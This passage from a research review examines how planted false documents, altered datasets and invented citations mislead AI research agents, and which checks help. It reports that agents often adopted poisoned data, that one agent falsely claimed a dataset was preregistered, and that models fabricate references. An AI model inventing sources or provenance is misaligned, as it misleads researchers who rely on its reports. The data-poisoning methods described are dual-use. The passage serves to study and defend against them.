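The numbers in this example are invented, because the researchers did not estimate these values for the whole benchmark. Suppose the agent finds a refutation 30% of the time (r), and gives the false answer 95% of the time without one and 60% of the time with one (δ₁). Its overall rate of false answers is then d = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.845, or about 85%. Raising r to 90% through better searching would lower d only to about 64%. Lowering δ₁ to 8% through better use of refutations, with r still at 30%, would lower d only to 69%. Both improvements together would lower it to 17%.

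Both kinds of failure occur in practice. The researchers traced three GPT-5.4 runs in detail:

- In the first, the agent stopped after two searches, before it had found anything that contradicted the false answer.
- In the second, the question asked for a branch whose battery storage was online. The agent retrieved a record showing that the falsely named branch had its battery under maintenance, but named that branch anyway.
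- In the third, the agent had found everything it needed by the seventh search, including a record that the falsely named supplier had delivered a shipment 36 minutes late. It retrieved that record again in the ninth search and still chose that supplier.

The researchers picked these runs as illustrations, but their overall counts suggest that failing to use a refutation is common. GPT-5.4 retrieved a complete set of records alongside the false document in 16 runs, and at least 10 of those ended in the false answer. When it received all the records and the false document in one prompt, it gave the false answer to only 8 of 100 questions. The model can evidently do the reasoning, but much less reliably when the evidence arrives in pieces. However, 16 runs is a small sample, and the agent saw only excerpts of up to 512 tokens from each document.

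A higher search limit would not necessarily help. Suppose an agent needs five more successful searches to refute a claim and has a 20% chance of stopping before each one. It will reach the refutation only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), whether its limit is 10 searches or 1,000. Many hypothesis generators cap the number of searches, but a cap doesn't make an agent keep checking a claim that already looks settled.

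### Asking the agent to verify

The researchers also tried adding instructions to the prompt. In the single run they used for comparison, GPT-5.4 answered 12 of the 100 questions correctly with the false document present. A general instruction to check the answer against the evidence and keep searching raised this to 28. A more specific instruction, to trust the underlying records if they disagreed with documents that might be summaries stating an answer directly, gave 67. Requiring at least two independent records for every answer gave 64.

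The specific instructions worked well partly because the researchers knew what the false documents looked like. A false scientific paper might not be a summary and might include tables of apparently detailed results.

GPT-5.4 scored 35 when the false claim appeared in an anonymous forum post, but 12 when it appeared in either a trade magazine or an official audit report. Trusting documents because they look official would therefore give little protection.

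### Planted datasets

Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested what happens when the data themselves are false. They asked three commercial agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, to research five social questions, including ones about hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. Among the data the agents could search, they placed a dataset altered to support a false conclusion, which they kept off the public internet. The prompts did not mention any particular dataset.

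The agents retrieved the false dataset in 84.22% of 450 runs. False results from it entered the agent's analysis or conclusions without a caveat in 49.56% of all runs, and with a caveat or partial warning in another 9.78%. Agents flagged a problem in only 6% of runs, and in most of these they treated it as an honest error. Counting runs with caveats, false results entered the analysis or conclusions about as often when the data had been altered to deny a real pattern (60.4%) as when it had been altered to exaggerate one (58.2%).

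The share of runs with a false conclusion fell from 61.3% with the simplest prompt to 26.7% with the prompt that most strongly asked for critical analysis. Part of this drop came from agents not downloading the false dataset at all, and the critical prompt did not reliably improve detection of the false data.

Agents that also retrieved genuine data sometimes still made the error, because they questioned the methods behind the genuine dataset and accepted the false one. One agent claimed that the false dataset came from a preregistered study, meaning one whose plan researchers published in advance, although nothing in the dataset supported this.

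The share of runs that accepted the data without a caveat ranged from 35.6% for self-driving cars to 68.9% for a newer question, whether using generative AI reduces people's motivation on later tasks. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the agents had weaker expectations about the newer question. If so, hypothesis generators are at particular risk, because they usually work on questions without settled answers. But the prompts also encouraged more scepticism on some topics than on others.

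All five topics were social and all the datasets were tables, so the results may not transfer to laboratory science. A model may have stronger priors in medicine or physics, but Gyevnár and colleagues point out that false data may also be harder to recognise in those fields.

### Invented references in published papers

Authors who use language models when writing papers can also add false sources accidentally. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, list 100 invented references that reviewers had missed. The company's page gives the number of affected papers as both 51 and 53, but Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, notes that the list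 itself covers 53. That is about 1.1% of the papers scanned.

Ansari sorted the 100 references by their main fault:

- 66 were complete inventions.
- 27 mixed real and false details, such as a real paper with the wrong authors.
- Four had a valid identifier that led to a different paper.
- Two contained unfilled placeholders, such as "Firstname Lastname".
- One had a plausible title for a paper that does not exist.

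Another 29 had a misleading identifier as a secondary fault, so software that only checks whether a link works could accept up to a third of the list.

An invented reference does not make a paper's own results false, as the NeurIPS board pointed out to Goldman (2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). The board also suggested that some authors may have given a model a partial citation and asked it to format the rest. That could explain many of the 27 partly correct references, but it is less convincing for the 66 complete inventions.

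The problem is growing in other fields too. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two large audits. One, published in *The Lancet*, found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. The other audit estimated that about 147,000 invented references appeared in 2025 across three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. This audit covered more archives, and its figure is probably also higher because the *Lancet* audit checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, which many invented references may lack.

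*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education, confirmed three invented references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports invented references in about 300 papers at language-processing conferences.

Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted at the time of the audit. Review articles had 16.7 invented references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other articles. Topaz became interested in the problem after an AI tool added a false reference to a commentary Topaz was writing. Topaz missed it when checking the commentary, but a journal editor caught it.

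*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), the source of the 147,000 estimate, reports that invented references spread through bibliographic databases that researchers and AI systems treat as factual. It also reports finding them in journals at every level of impact, so searching only prestigious journals would not exclude them.

A search can return a sentence that cites a paper that does not exist. Suppose a review claims that cold raises the level of some protein in the fingers of Raynaud's patients and cites an invented paper as support. A system could extract the claim as a triple and link it to the review, and the claim would look well sourced. Looking up the reference would not turn up the paper, but this alone would not prove that the paper was invented, because citation errors can make real papers hard to find too.

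Ansari suggests that models may also learn invented references in training and repeat them. The evidence is one false reference that appeared in a preprint and later in a NeurIPS paper. However, both titles contain "NFL-BA", so the authors may have kept the reference from their own earlier draft.

### Hypotheses built on false premises

A new hypothesis can't be checked against existing records the way answers in DRNoise can be checked against the delivery records. Suppose a system combines the false claim about the protein with a genuine paper on a drug that blocks it, and proposes the drug for Raynaud's. The reasoning is sound, and the idea would pass a novelty check because nobody has published it before. A trial would probably fail, but the failure alone wouldn't show whether the problem was the dose, the choice of patients or the premise.

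The risk grows with each premise, as it does with each link in a chain of papers. If three findings each have a 5% chance of being false, there is about a 14% chance that at least one is.

Hypothesis generation may be less vulnerable than the task in DRNoise in one respect. The false document in DRNoise answers the question directly, while a false paper in a literature set is one of several, and the model could build an idea without it. But in the Nuremberg study, one or two papers were the main sources for every part of most ideas, so a false paper could easily dominate some of them. Systems that look for inspirations also favor findings that few people have used, and a fabricated finding fits that description. Overall, I expect hypothesis generators to be at least as vulnerable, though the evidence is indirect.

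Researchers could use the design of DRNoise to test hypothesis generators directly. They could give a generator the same problem with and without one false paper, count how many of its proposals depend on the false claim, and check whether the novelty checker or the LLM judge detected it. The test would require no laboratory work.

A false claim can also gain apparent support over time. Chauhan warns that AI output re-enters the literature as preprints and cited papers, which later systems can retrieve as further evidence. Ten AI-written reports based on one planted dataset would look like ten separate findings. The claim may also become broader as it spreads. Chauhan cites a study in which language models overgeneralised scientific claims in 26–73% of their summaries.

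### Checking sources, premises and data

The simplest defence is to check that every cited paper exists and that its title, authors and identifier match. This catches invented references but does not test whether a real paper's findings are true. It also needs human review, because automatic checks flag many genuine references. In *Testing Our Foundations*, researchers confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented, though their standard of proof was deliberately strict.

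Gyevnár and colleagues tested two defences against planted data. When they instructed the agent to act as an honest, critical and statistically careful scientist, 16.67% of runs still reported a false result without a caveat. When they also had it audit each dataset, no runs did. For the audit, the agent searched for credible papers that used the dataset, looked at download counts and similar signs of use, and ran simple statistical checks. It also compared the dataset with others on the same topic and considered whether someone might have manipulated it.

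Even with the audit, agents used the false dataset in 40% of runs, and 8.67% of runs contained false results, though with caveats or a partial warning. The audit also advised against genuine datasets in three cases, a false alarm rate of 2%. Gyevnár and colleagues designed it for a threat they already understood, and caution that stopping a more determined adversary might require further measures.

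Running several agents also improves detection. With the critical-scientist instruction, detection rose by 41 percentage points when a dataset counted as suspicious if any one of the three agents flagged it. The gain was large because the agents rarely flagged the same runs. This rule would presumably also produce more false alarms.

A new hypothesis has no independent corroboration by definition, but a system can require corroboration for its premises. Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's was new, but several papers supported each half of it. This rule would have excluded the single paper behind Robin's first ROCK inhibitor. A reasonable compromise is to keep such ideas and mark the premise as resting on one source. The system should also count papers that share a dataset as one source, or the ten AI-written reports would pass.

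Tracing a claim to its data has the best measured results for answering questions, since GPT-5.4 answered 91 of 100 DRNoise questions correctly when given every record. However, the raw data behind scientific papers is often unpublished, and planted datasets show that data can be false too. In the audit, inconsistency with other datasets was the strongest predictor that an agent would rate a dataset as high risk, but there may be no other datasets to compare with a truly new measurement.

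In that case, the laboratory can repeat the measurement before it tests the hypothesis. In the invented Raynaud's example, it would measure the protein in a few patients' fingers before and after cooling, which is much cheaper than a trial of the drug.
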